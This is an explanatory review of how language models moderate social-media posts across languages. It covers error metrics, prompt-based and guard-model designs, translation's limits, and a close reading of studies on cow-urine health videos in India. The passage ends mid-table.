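# Cultural grounding for language-model content moderation across languages

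## How language models judge posts in many languages

Content moderation means checking what people post online against a platform's rules and deciding what to leave up, restrict or remove. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes machine-learning classifiers as the first line of moderation on almost all major social networks, while people mostly review edge cases and appeals or label training data. Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, are now taking over part of this work. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, says its newer systems cover the languages of 98% of people online. But a model may parse a post without difficulty and still lack the local knowledge needed to tell a prayer from a threat.

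### One post, from rule to appeal

A student in Tunis who passes the school-leaving exam might write on a social network, "Allahu akbar, j'ai eu mon bac!" The sentence is half Arabic, in Latin letters, and half French, and means "God is great, I passed my baccalaureate".

Moderation of the post starts with a written policy, which in this case bans praise of terrorism. Such policies are long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in the policy of Bluesky, a smaller social network, and 26,298 in Meta's, most of them detailed instructions for enforcement. In *Content Moderation in the Global South*, an 18-month study of Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) found that American companies typically apply one policy worldwide. TikTok adapts its rules on cultural matters to the region.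 Company staff defended the single policy as equal treatment and as a barrier against governments that want dissent removed, but it means that companies judge posts in Tunis by rules rooted in American law and norms. Regional rules, however, can work against users who challenge local norms.

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the model receives a task instruction, the policy, the post, and the account's name, biography and stated country. It returns a probability that the post violates the policy, and the system compares this probability with a threshold. If the student's post gets 0.7 and the threshold is 0.6, the system counts the post as a violation.

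For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 experts who build moderation tools or language technology for the same four languages. One of them, who worked at Meta, said that Western media print phrases such as "Allahu akbar" mostly in reports on terrorism, and that models trained on those reports learn the association, while local people use the phrase for everyday joy and sorrow. This may explain the 0.7 score, but it is one practitioner's account and doesn't include an error rate.

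The platform may then remove the post, limit its reach or send it to a human reviewer. Many systems reserve human review for verdicts with low confidence, which works only if the model's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong. If the model gave a wrong verdict on the student's post with high confidence, no reviewer would see the post. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models that return a choice with a confidence value. One model's confidence helped to separate right verdicts from wrong ones in several settings, while the other's was less useful.

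If the student's appeal reaches a person, the outcome depends on who that person is. Elswah and colleagues found that moderators from a single country often handle content from their whole region, including dialects they do not speak. Any Arabic speaker would clear the student, but a moderator in another country might be more likely to misjudge a post in Tunisian slang.

### Counting the errors

Removing the student's post would be a false positive, which means the system flags a post that breaks no rule. A false negative is a post that breaks the rules but that the system misses. The invented counts below cover 1,000 posts, 50 of which break the rules.

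| | Breaks the rules | Breaks no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 30 (false positives) |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 920 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, which in the table is 30 of 60, or 0.50. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system catches, here 30 of 50, or 0.60. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.55. It falls sharply when either one is low. Accuracy is of little use when harmful posts are rare. A system that flagged nothing would get 95% of posts right, the same as the system in the table.

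Majumdar and colleagues labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts by hand and judged 2.7% of them unsafe. Bluesky's own system flagged only unsafe posts but missed 88% of them (precision 1.00, recall 0.12, F1 0.22). Google's Gemini 3.5, with the full policy in its prompt, had a higher F1 score but produced many more false positives (precision 0.55, recall 0.67, F1 0.60). The sample contained only about 27 unsafe posts, so a handful of different verdicts would shift these figures noticeably.

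Published error rates need the same care. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Dividing mistakes by all posts in the invented table gives only 3%, although half of the flagged posts are innocent. Averages across languages can also mislead. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed a test that scored the harmlessness of chatbots' answers in ten languages. Vicuna, an early open model, averaged 69 out of 100 but scored 18 in Bengali.

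### Three designs

The older design is a classifier that developers train on labelled posts. People mark thousands of examples as violating or acceptable, and training adjusts the model until its outputs match their labels. The model is not given the policy text, so it has to infer the rule from the labelled examples, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. Classifiers are fast and inexpensive to run, and OpenAI reports that, with tens of thousands of good labels, they can still outperform a model that works directly from the policy. When the rules change, the platform needs new labels and has to retrain the classifier. A classifier for Tamil also needs Tamil labels, or some substitute for them. Mazzoni and Failla, reviewing earlier tests, add that classifiers tend to rely on words for identity groups and have difficulty with counter-speech, which answers or debunks harmful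 speech and often repeats its words.

A platform can instead put the policy in a prompt and give it to a general language model along with the post. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) explain in *Policy-as-Prompt* that moderators can then change the rule by editing text, with no labelling or retraining. The wording matters a good deal. Majumdar and colleagues found that, on random Bluesky posts, adding detailed enforcement rules to bare definitions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Supplying past decisions as examples worked almost as well as written rules (0.59 against 0.60 for Gemini) but cost about three times as much.

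Palla and colleagues warn that this responsiveness to wording has a drawback, because switching from paragraphs to bullet points or changing the punctuation can alter the output. Neumann and colleagues point out that a moderation prompt ranks below the instructions of the company that built the model, so a platform that thinks it is setting hard rules is adding to a set of instructions it does not control. Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026), in *Bending the Rules*, make a similar point using the legal distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving unreasonably fast is a standard. Facebook spent years making its hate-speech policy more like a rule, but language models apply it more like a standard, flexibly and less predictably.

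A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, usually to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Meta's Llama Guard, the best-known family, takes a list of harm categories as input. According to *PL-Guard* (2025), a paper on safety testing in Polish, it supports eight languages, which do not include Arabic. Beyond English, it misses many unsafe prompts, but most of what it flags is unsafe. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a newer guard model, reports that Llama Guard 3 has a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.58 on unsafe chatbot prompts in many languages, and that its recall drops to 0.29 on a harder multilingual set. Moderating social media posts is a different task, and on the random Bluesky posts a Llama Guard model reached an F1 of 0.14, against 0.44 for the general model it was built on. Supplying the full platform policy did not close the gap.

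OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard combines these designs, since it is a guard model that applies whatever policy the developer writes. Platforms can also use different designs in sequence. OpenAI first runs small classifiers tuned for high recall, then passes only the content they flag to a slower model that reasons from the policy. If the small classifiers work poorly in Swahili, harmful Swahili posts may never reach the slower model.

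### Scarce data, mixed languages and borrowed letters

Elswah and colleagues define a low-resource language as one that lacks good and varied training data, however many people speak it. Tamil qualifies despite having about 80 million speakers. English, which 16% of the world's people speak, accounts for almost 64% of websites. Safety research also concentrates on English. Among the 2024 conference and workshop papers that Yong and colleagues surveyed, 118 dealt only with English and 35 dealt with any other language, alone or in a group of languages.

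Code-mixing is the use of two or more languages in one sentence or phrase. For example, the Kenyan protesters' hashtag #TupataneTuesday joins an English weekday to a Swahili word for "let's meet each other". Before a model processes text, software called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces, mostly based on how often strings of letters occur. The meaningful parts of *tupatane* are *tu-* (we), *-pat-* (meet) and *-ane* (each other). The experts whom Shahid and colleagues interviewed said that tokenizers designed around English often split such words in the wrong places, so their meaning is lost.

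Transliteration means writing a language in another script, as when Tamil speakers type in Latin letters. A Tamil researcher in the same study gave the example of "Aammaa", which can be a drawn-out "yes" or a distortion of the word for "mother" that appears in gendered slurs. Tools for collecting posts often mislabel romanized text as English, so it can be left out of the training data for its actual language. Many of the interviewees' complaints concern older multilingual models such as mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, and current models may handle some of these problems better.

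The student's nine syllables of French and romanized Maghrebi Arabic combine all of these difficulties.

### Four places for translation

Translation into or out of English is the usual remedy for scarce data. The term can refer to four different operations, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

A platform can use translate-then-classify, in which software translates the post into English and a model judges the translation. This might even help the student, since "God is great" is probably less associated with terrorism than the Arabic phrase is.

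Developers can translate the training data. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, built a guard model for 17 languages from 1.91 million samples, 1.47 million of them machine translations. They copied the safety labels from the English originals onto the translations. When people checked 50 items per language, they rated the translations 81 out of 100 on average, and their majority verdicts of "harmful" or "safe" nearly always matched between the English and translated versions. The check supports the claim that translation preserved the meaning of the English items, but those items may not resemble what people write in Thai or Polish. Hate and non-violent crime were the most common harm categories in the translated set, while sexual content and sex crimes were the most common in a smaller set of real multilingual conversations. The two sets differ in more than language, so translation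 may not be the whole cause. Adding the real conversations to the training data made the model more robust.

*CREST* (2025) extends the method to 100 languages by training on 13 well-resourced ones. *CultureGuard* (2025) refines it by adapting English examples to the target culture before translating them. It then translates them back into English to check whether an English safety model still assigns the same label. This check would miss a harm that is no longer apparent in English.

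The policy is the third thing that can be translated. Former Quechua moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they had many problems applying a policy that had come to them from English by way of Spanish. The posts stayed in their original language, but the moderators worked from a translated policy. A model does too when a platform translates its prompt.

Finally, researchers translate the test set. *AprielGuard* (2025) machine-translates English safety tests into eight languages because good multilingual tests are scarce. Even a test carefully translated by people may measure something other than moderation. The multilingual evidence in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) is a professionally translated general-knowledge exam, which OpenAI states does not directly assess classifying content under a policy. The larger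 model at its highest effort scored 85% in Spanish, 73% in Swahili and 60% in Yoruba. When both the training data and the test are translated from English, a model can score well without being trained or tested on many sentences that a native speaker wrote.

### What a post does in its own community

Some failures come from a lack of local knowledge and have little to do with vocabulary or grammar. A researcher told Shahid and colleagues that "shuttlecock" is a slur in India for Muslim women who wear the burqa. The word is already English, so translation into English leaves it unchanged. To catch the insult, a system needs cultural grounding, which is access to local knowledge of what a post means and does in its community. That knowledge can come from training, from information the system retrieves, or from people.

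Religious language is especially demanding in this way. Sacred vocabulary is religious wording whose force depends on the speaker, the setting and the tradition. The student's "Allahu akbar" is a simple case. Cultural inversion, the use of a community's own words or symbols for the opposite of their usual purpose, is harder to judge. Imagine an Indian doctor who mocks a video selling cow urine as medicine by adopting the seller's reverent tone and calling the drink *amrit*, the nectar of immortality. The doctor's reply is hard to tell apart from the original post because nearly all the words are the same.

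Translation can put the doctor's words into a language that the model handles well. A prompt can state the rule and add local facts, such as that "shuttlecock" is used as a slur, but only those the team knows and thinks to include. The dispute is over which misjudgements better translation and better prompts can fix, and which persist until the system gets local knowledge from somewhere else.

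## The argument that translation and prompts cannot supply culture

Critics argue that translating a post or rewording a prompt cannot give a model local knowledge it lacks. Khan, Kandala and colleagues (2026), in *When Cow Urine Cures Constipation on YouTube*, drew this conclusion from a small study of Indian health videos and called for new training data, benchmarks and evaluation methods instead. A mathematical proof supports the claim about translation, but it covers fewer cases than critics need. The claim about prompts holds only in a narrow form. Policy categories are also cultural, so even a correct reading of a post can lead to a disputed verdict.

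### Posts that become identical in English

Hindi has three common words for "you" where English has one. Speakers use *aap* to show respect and *tum* with friends. They use *tu* with close family and with God, but also to belittle a stranger.

Suppose 100 Hindi comments reach a classifier as the same English sentence, "What do you know about this?" In 30 of them, the writer uses *tu* to demean a lower-caste stranger, which the platform's policy bans. The other 70 are polite questions. The classifier gets the same input each time, so it gives the same verdict. If it flags the sentence, it wrongly flags 70 polite questions, and if it doesn't, it misses 30 insults. Any classifier that sees only the English therefore makes at least 30 errors, or averages at least 30 if it flags at random.

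For a whole platform, the minimum number of errors is

Σ min(harmful originals, harmless originals),

where the sum runs over all the distinct English sentences that the translator produces. A sentence whose originals are all harmless adds nothing to the sum. So a translator can lose a good deal of nuance without forcing any errors, as long as the posts it merges deserve the same verdict.

Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove a general version of this argument. The data processing inequality is the principle in information theory that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Their first theorem is a counterpart for two-class classification: the best possible classifier of processed data, such as translated text, makes at least as many errors as the best possible classifier of the original data.

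The minimum of 30 applies only to a classifier that receives just the English sentence. The 30 comments would become distinguishable again if the translator added a note such as "insulting form of 'you'", if the Hindi text were sent along with the translation, or if the model read Hindi directly. The model would still have to interpret *tu* correctly when it comes from a stranger. The theorem also does not cover a human translator who looks up the rest of the conversation and adds information that the comment itself lacks.

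It is hard to tell how often real translations merge posts in this way. In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026), two native speakers per language pair rated, on a four-level scale, how well 50 machine-translated meme captions kept their meaning. German to English scored 4.00, Arabic 3.75, Bengali 3.00 and Spanish 2.89. Bengali sarcasm often turned into harmless statements, and Arabic dialect and regional political references became generic phrases, so hateful memes escaped detection. Spanish scored lowest despite having plenty of training data, which suggests that the difficulty lies partly in the memes. But the ratings only measure how well captions kept their meaning, and a caption can lose meaning without becoming identical to one with a different label.

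### Why translation can still help

The theorem compares the best possible classifiers, which no platform has. If a model that reads Hindi poorly makes 45 errors on the same 100 comments, it does worse than a system that translates the comments and flags none of them, which makes 30 errors.

Turgeman and Tirer also prove that processing can help a good classifier that has learned from a limited number of examples. In their simplified setting, each item is a list of *d* numbers. The classifier learns the average of each class from *N* examples and assigns a new item to the nearer average. Its error rate is approximately

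Q( √S ÷ √(1 + (d/2S + 1)/N + d/(4SN²)) ),

where *S* measures how far apart the classes are and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. Processing that discards the numbers irrelevant to the classes lowers *d* and leaves *S* unchanged. With *S* = 4 and 50 examples of each class, cutting *d* from 1,000 to 100 reduces the error rate from about 14% to about 4%. With unlimited examples it is about 2% either way, and the benefit disappears.

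Translation may help in a similar way, by removing spelling variants and mixed scripts that are rare in a model's training data. However, the processing in the proof preserves the difference between the classes, while a translator that turns *tu* and *aap* into "you" discards it.

Translation can also help for a simpler reason. When a classifier is trained on one kind of data and applied to another, processing that brings the new data closer to the training data should improve its accuracy, as Turgeman and Tirer note in passing. This applies to a classifier trained on English and used on Hindi. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026), a survey, describes translation into English as a potentially good strategy that may lose social and cultural context. Whether the gain outweighs the loss has to be measured for each model and language.

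### A detector that removes the debunkers

Linguists distinguish what a word refers to from its connotations (the associations it carries) and its pragmatic meaning (what a speaker does by using it in a particular setting). "Nectar" fairly translates what *amrit* refers to but loses most of its sacred connotation. The pragmatic meaning may be missing from the Hindi text as well. *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* (2025) points out that even similar texts differ pragmatically, depending on the speaker, their intent and the surroundings. "Cow urine is *amrit*" is praise from a seller and mockery from a doctor known for debunking. To tell which is meant, even a model that reads perfect Hindi needs information about the speaker, as does the classifier that sees only English.

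An invented example shows how this can affect counter-speech. Of 100 videos about cow urine as medicine, 80 promote it and 20 debunk it. A detector that flags every video containing sacred vocabulary would flag 90% of the promoting videos and 60% of the debunking ones, because many debunkers adopt the sellers' wording.

| | Promoting (80) | Debunking (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 72 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 8 |

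The detector removes 12 of the 20 debunking videos, even though its precision of 86% (72 of 84) and recall of 90% would be respectable for a moderation system. Flagging all 100 videos would give the same number of correct verdicts (80) and a slightly higher F1 score (0.89 against 0.88).

The detector is already as good as its information allows. Of the 84 videos with sacred vocabulary, 12 are debunking videos, so giving all 84 the same label produces at least 12 errors. The 16 videos without it are split evenly, so giving them all the same label produces 8 more. The minimum is therefore 20 errors, which is how many the detector makes. To do better, it would need other information, such as the speaker's tone or identity.

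Suppose that a new version recognises most of the mockery and flags only 2 of the 20 debunking videos. Recall stays at 90% and precision rises from 86% to 97%. A platform that looked only at these two figures might see a moderate improvement and not notice that the old version had wrongly flagged most of the debunking videos. The change is clearer in the false positive rate on counter-speech, which falls from 60% to 10%. Precision also depends on the mix of videos. If promoting and debunking videos were equally common, the original detector's precision would be only 60%.

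Language models do more than look for sacred words, so their error rates may be much lower than in this example. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured error rates for English counter-speech in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. GPT-4, now an old model, labelled 8.9% of replies to hate speech as hateful and 10.2% of replies to misinformation as misinformation.

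### What a fixed prompt can add

A moderation prompt is usually the same for every post. It can change the rule the model applies and the cues it attends to, and it can state general facts, for example that debunkers sometimes call cow urine *amrit* in mockery. But a fixed prompt adds no information about any particular post. If a seller and a doctor post identical sentences, the model still receives identical inputs when the same 500 words of instructions are added to both.

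This limit matters only when the post lacks the cue that the model needs. If the doctor ends the video with a joke at the seller's expense, the cue is there, and a better prompt may get the model to use it. Gligorić and colleagues explained to GPT-4 the difference between using harmful words and mentioning them, gave it examples and asked it to reason step by step. False positives on counter-speech fell from 8.9% to 1.6% for hate speech and from 10.2% to 4.2% for misinformation. But recall of harmful posts also fell slightly, from 80% to 78% and from 92% to 90% respectively.

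The test favors prompts in one respect. Much of the counter-speech openly rejected the claim it repeated, and the models made fewer errors when the disagreement was blunt, with words like "fake" or "lying". Cultural inversion is seldom so blunt. A debunker who speaks reverently throughout and relies on the audience to get the joke gives the model much less evidence of disagreement.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) suggests a deeper limit on prompts. It treats a trained model as a predictor that has learned many tasks and uses the prompt to identify the current one. On this view, a prompt can select a task that training covered, but a substantially new task may require changes to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The experiments used small networks trained to predict flips of coins with every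 possible bias. An optimised prompt could adapt a network to a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. No prompt could fully adapt it to sequences that came from either a 20% coin or an 80% coin, although changing the weights could. A prompt of mostly tails points to the first coin, one of mostly heads points to the second, and an even mixture points to a fair coin, which is neither.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that a model can take in only a limited amount of new information from an optimised prompt, however long the prompt is.

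Neither result gives the critics much support. Applying a known policy to Tamil slang is probably not a new task for a large model, and Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to say what would count as a new task for a model that size. A general limit on memory does not rule out a glossary of 200 slurs either, though someone has to update it as slang changes. Retrieval, which looks up information relevant to each post and adds it to the prompt, avoids the main limit because the added text varies by post. Its success depends on whether the right information exists and the search finds it.

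### When informed readers disagree

Even a model that interprets every post correctly has to apply the platform's categories. A grandmother in Uttar Pradesh might post a video saying that cow urine purifies the house before a ceremony, on a platform that bans false health claims. One Hindu viewer may take "purifies" as a statement about ritual, which no laboratory could refute. Another may point out that families will hear it as a statement about germs. Both viewers understand the language and the custom, but the policy depends on a boundary between medicine and ritual that the grandmother may not draw.

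A label is contested when informed readers disagree about it. If ten readers split six to four, any single verdict contradicts at least four of them, for much the same reason that merged translations force errors. If a test set records only the majority view, a model that gives the minority's verdict is marked wrong, even though it may have understood the post.

*Mod-Guide* (2026), which presents a tool for moderating insensitive speech about Indigenous and religious minorities, cites earlier work showing that views of what is harmful, and how harmful, vary considerably across cultures. Keydar and colleagues add that even the form of a policy is a political choice. A strict rule is predictable but catches some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones, as Meta's former ban on praising listed individuals as "shaheed" (roughly, martyr) did. A flexible standard can fit the case better, but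 it leaves the decision to the person or language model applying it. Better translation cannot settle whose view of harm should prevail. A clearer prompt can impose one view consistently, which may be useful, but it will not persuade people who disagree.

### Missing, unused or contested

Cultural errors can come from missing knowledge, where the model lacks the fact it needs, or from unused knowledge, where it has the fact but does not apply it unless prompted. The debate often treats every cultural error as missing knowledge, but remedies should work differently in each case.

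| | Missing knowledge | Unused knowledge | Contested label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into English | No help, unless the translator adds the fact | Helps or harms, depending on the language in which the model recalls the fact best | Cannot settle the dispute |
| Better prompt | Helps only if it states the fact | Should help, even without stating the fact | Can enforce one side's view |
| Retrieval | Helps if someone has written the fact down and the search finds it | Should help as a reminder | Can show the model that people disagree |
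| Training | Helps if the data contain the fact | Helps if the examples reward applying it | Teaches the view of whoever labelled the data |

When a model misjudges a post, a platform could check whether the relevant cultural knowledge was missing from the model or just unused. It would first ask several informed locals for a verdict and set aside the posts they disagree on. For the rest, it would name the community in the prompt without explaining anything. If that corrects the verdict, the knowledge was probably there but unused. If the verdict is corrected only when the prompt states the relevant cultural fact, the knowledge was probably missing. The platform would name the community before stating the fact because stating the fact can correct both kinds of error.

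*Through the Prism of Culture* (Chhikara, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2025) tested five models on twelve cases about local Indian customs, one of which may be an example of missing knowledge. In that case, a mechanic from a village in Uttar Pradesh wants to marry a woman of his own caste from the same village without upsetting anyone. Custom in much of northern India forbids marriage within the village, partly because villagers of the same caste often belong to the same clan. All five models approved the match. They seemed to know the rules about caste and clan but not the one about villages. But they may have known the village rule and failed to connect it to the mechanic's question, and in other cases they described customs well but applied them badly.

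The evidence that models have cultural knowledge they don't use is stronger. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered "green". Seven models usually gave at least 10% more correct answers when asked in English with the user's country named than when asked in the local language without it. The gap was smaller for larger models, and it shrank sharply when the researchers added a single local word, such as the name of a dish. By the same logic, a post that contains *amrit* may already give the model a useful hint. But naming the country also made the models' stories more uniform and more stereotyped. This could be a serious drawback for moderation, because the stereotypical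 use of *amrit* is reverent, and a debunker depends on the model detecting an exception to that use.

In *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared how models answer questions about cultural taboos with how they apply those taboos when giving advice. They used more than 2,000 taboos from 77 countries and territories, such as giving a green hat to a Chinese man, which implies that his wife is unfaithful. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 71% of direct yes-or-no questions about the taboos correctly, but when a taboo was hidden in an ordinary request for advice, 87% of its answers overlooked or endorsed the offensive act. Guessing inflates the 71%, but even if the model could reliably answer only 42% of the questions and guessed the other 58%, missing knowledge alone could not explain an 87% failure rate.

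*AdaCultureSafe* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation between models' knowledge of a custom and how respectfully they responded to offensive questions about it. Since the models scored high on knowledge for most countries, there was little variation in knowledge to correlate with respect. More usefully, drawing out the model's own knowledge while it composed its answer raised its respect score by 12 percentage points, which matches the table's prediction for unused knowledge. However, both studies tested chatbots' answers. In moderation, the model is asked directly whether something is wrong with a post, and that question may itself bring out relevant knowledge.

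### If the model already knows

Perhaps the best reply to the critics is that large multilingual models already hold most of the relevant local knowledge. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested about 80 models in 13 languages, asking general questions and questions about the local culture, each in English and in the local language. The performance gap between English and the local language on general questions shows how much worse a model handles the local language. If the gap is smaller on cultural questions, the local language must be helping in some other way, which the researchers interpret as better access to local knowledge.

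For Telugu and Nepali, switching from English lowered the models' estimated ability by 1.22 log-odds on general questions but only 0.27 on cultural ones. A model with a 70% chance of answering correctly in English would drop to 41% on a general question and 64% on a cultural one. After correcting for the drop on general questions, the local language had an advantage on cultural questions in 98% of the combinations of model and language. The proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered most cultural questions better in the local language even without the correction.

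This weakens both the claim that the knowledge is missing and the case for translate-then-classify with the strongest models. For smaller models and less-resourced languages, answers still tended to be better in English. The study is limited as evidence about moderation because its questions came largely from exams and similar regional sources, which are more likely to cover history and customs than a new slur. The questions were also multiple-choice, so the model never had to notice for itself that a cultural fact was relevant, the step where He and colleagues found most of the problems.

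Another reply is that human moderators fail too. Elswah and colleagues found that they often judge posts from countries and dialects they do not know. A model should therefore be compared with the reviewer the platform would actually assign, who may have no more local knowledge than the model. This is a good argument against holding models to the standard of an ideal local reader, but it does not show that either models or reviewers can do without local knowledge. *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (2026), a study of harmful conversations on the chat platform Discord, also starts from the possibility that people and models rely on different cues and fail in different ways. Fifty outside moderators will have different gaps in their knowledge, and when two of them disagree about a video, the platform can send it to someone who knows the region. If one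 model replaces them all and takes a debunker's *amrit* for praise, it is likely to make the same mistake in every similar video, and again when the debunkers appeal.

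## A close reading of cow-urine health videos in India

Khan and colleagues drew their conclusion about prompts from 30 YouTube videos about *gomutra*, or cow urine, which many Hindus regard as purifying and some people promote as medicine. A second study by the same five researchers covers 100 videos and complicates that conclusion. In both studies, the researchers found that debunkers use some of the language of tradition, but they did not ask a model to decide whether a video broke a platform's rules.

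### A sacred substance and a medical claim

Hindus have used five products of the cow (milk, curd, ghee, urine and dung) for purification since ancient times, according to *Traditional knowledge on zootherapeutic uses by the Saharia tribe of Rajasthan, India*, a study of remedies made from animals. Ayurveda, India's traditional system of medicine, also uses cow urine. It calls the urine *Amrita* and *Sanjivani*, according to Randhawa (2010) in *Cow urine distillate as bioenhancer*, a letter to a medical journal. *Sanjivani* is also the name of a life-restoring herb in the epic Ramayana. A speaker who calls cow urine *amrit* may therefore be using an inherited name rather than a metaphor invented to sell it.

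Classical Ayurvedic practice is narrower than some of the videos suggest. In a sympathetic newspaper article, *Gaumutra in perspective*, Gupta (2026) explains that it rarely recommends raw cow urine and prefers a distillate or a mixture. One promotional video simply tells overweight people to drink cow urine and calls it a permanent solution to constipation. Someone who knows Ayurveda could object to that advice using the tradition's own teachings.

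Laboratory research has found some biological activity in cow urine. *Identification of bioactive components behind the antimicrobial activity of cow urine* cites studies in which cow urine acted against bacteria such as *E. coli*. In June 2026, researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Roorkee reported that cow urine distillate contains compounds active against the chikungunya virus, according to webindia123's *Roorkee scientists identify antiviral compounds in Ayurvedic cow urine distillate against Chikungunya* (2026). These results don't show that drinking cow urine cures anyone. Lekhi (2026) defends the research in *Gau Mutra* but accepts that the findings come mainly from laboratory and animal studies.

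Evidence from people is limited. Chandrashekar, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory randomized open-label clinical trial of Triphalā Kaṣāya vaginal douche (Yoni prakṣālana)*, studied 32 women with a yeast infection, half of whom received a herbal douche with cow-urine distillate added. Symptoms seemed to improve sooner in that group, but the researchers describe the result as a basis for further hypotheses, and the trial did not test drinking the distillate. Newschecker's *Cow Urine Has Anti-Infective Properties, Can Cure Ailments?* (2025) reports that India's leading veterinary research institute found at least 14 kinds of harmful bacteria in raw urine from healthy cattle. A former director of the institute objected that the study had not tested the distillate, the form he recommends drinking.

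Some promoters mix facts with exaggeration, and a moderator needs specific knowledge to separate them. In one video, a promoter claims that a patent covers the use of cow urine in cancer medicines and shows the certificate. US patents on cow-urine distillate exist. Randhawa describes one in which the distillate made the cancer drug Taxol more potent against breast cancer cells in laboratory tests. If the video refers to that patent, the certificate is genuine, but it is not evidence that cow urine treats cancer in patients. A model could miss this distinction even if it understood all the religious terms in the video.

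The subject is also political. Hindustan Times' *'Gaumutra expert'* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the opposition politician Priyanka Gandhi called V. Kamakoti, the director of IIT Madras, a "gaumutra (cow urine) expert" in Parliament. Kamakoti had publicly praised the medicinal value of cow urine the year before. Neither word is an insult, and a reader who didn't know this background might take the phrase literally. About 215 academics protested in an open letter that mockery was no substitute for reasoned engagement, according to The New Indian Express' *Academicians object to Priyanka Gandhi's 'gau mutra expert' dig at IIT Madras* (2026). They understood the remark as a jibe, so the dispute was over whether it was acceptable.

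### Thirty videos in English translation

Khan and colleagues searched YouTube for terms such as "gomutra" and "cow urine" and kept 30 videos in Hindi, Urdu or English. One researcher judged that 24 of them promoted cow urine and 6 debunked it. OpenAI's Whisper, with its language set to Hindi, transcribed the speech, and GPT-4 translated the non-English transcripts into English. The transcripts had a word error rate of 7% in a sample of about five videos, and nobody evaluated the translations.

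GPT-4o then listed the traditional terms in each transcript, such as *amrit* or "divine", and the scientific or pseudo-scientific ones, such as "antioxidants" or "toxins".

| Terms per 100 words (approximate) | Promoting (24 videos) | Debunking (6 videos) |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Scientific | 3.2 | 1.5 |

Promoters used more of both traditional and scientific terms than debunkers did, and favored traditional ones. Debunkers mixed the two more evenly. Khan and colleagues see this mixture as a sensible strategy, because an audience that trusts traditional medicine may dismiss a purely scientific reply as alien or elitist. They predict that a model trained to treat dense traditional vocabulary as a sign of misinformation will mistakenly flag such debunkers.

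Their figures suggest that this error might be less common than they expect. Their Mann–Whitney test in effect compares every promoting video with every debunking one, which makes 144 pairs (24 × 6). The promoting video had the higher density of traditional terms in 130.5 of these pairs, or 91%, with ties counting as half. So even a detector that measured only density would rank most of these debunking videos below most of the promoting ones. A detector that reacted to any traditional term would do much worse, because a debunking video of 700 words would contain about seven.

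The densities may also be unreliable. The prompt asked GPT-4o to list each term only once, so if the densities were calculated directly from those lists, longer videos will tend to look less traditional than they are. With six debunking videos, one or two unusual speakers could noticeably shift that group's average.

The study also briefly compares male and female speakers. The 20 men used words of certainty such as "never" and "permanent" 5.64 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.67 for the 13 women. Men also said "I" about four times as often, while women said "we" or "our" slightly more often (8.94 compared with 7.89). Khan and colleagues warn that a model that searches for absolute claims may miss women who promote cow urine in gentler language. This is plausible, but they did not compare any model's error rates for men and women.

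### How debunkers use the language of tradition

A count of traditional terms does not show how a debunker uses them. The speaker might quote a seller, mock the seller by sounding reverent, or argue as a believer that the seller misuses the tradition. Recognizing each of these is a quite different task for a model. Khan and colleagues print excerpts only from videos that promote cow urine, so readers can't tell how common each kind of debunking was.

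*Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (2026) includes AI-generated scripts from a related debate. In one, the speaker repeats neighbourhood talk that a childless woman is under a curse and should get *jhaad-phook*, a folk healing ritual, from a *baba*, or faith healer. The speaker then says, "But the truth is this", and explains that infertility has physical causes that a doctor can test for.

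A believer could have written about the first fifth of the script. A model that saw only those lines, or that reacted mainly to words such as "curse" and "baba", might flag it. But the script makes its turn to debunking explicit, and Gligorić and colleagues found that models made fewer errors when counter-speech disagreed openly. The script is therefore a real example of debunking in local idiom, but one that is easier for a model to classify than the reverent parody of an *amrit* seller. Neither this script nor the published excerpts about cow urine include an example of that harder case.

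### GPT-4o and traditional vocabulary

To check GPT-4o's lists, a native Hindi speaker on the research team marked the terms in a third of the transcripts by hand.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
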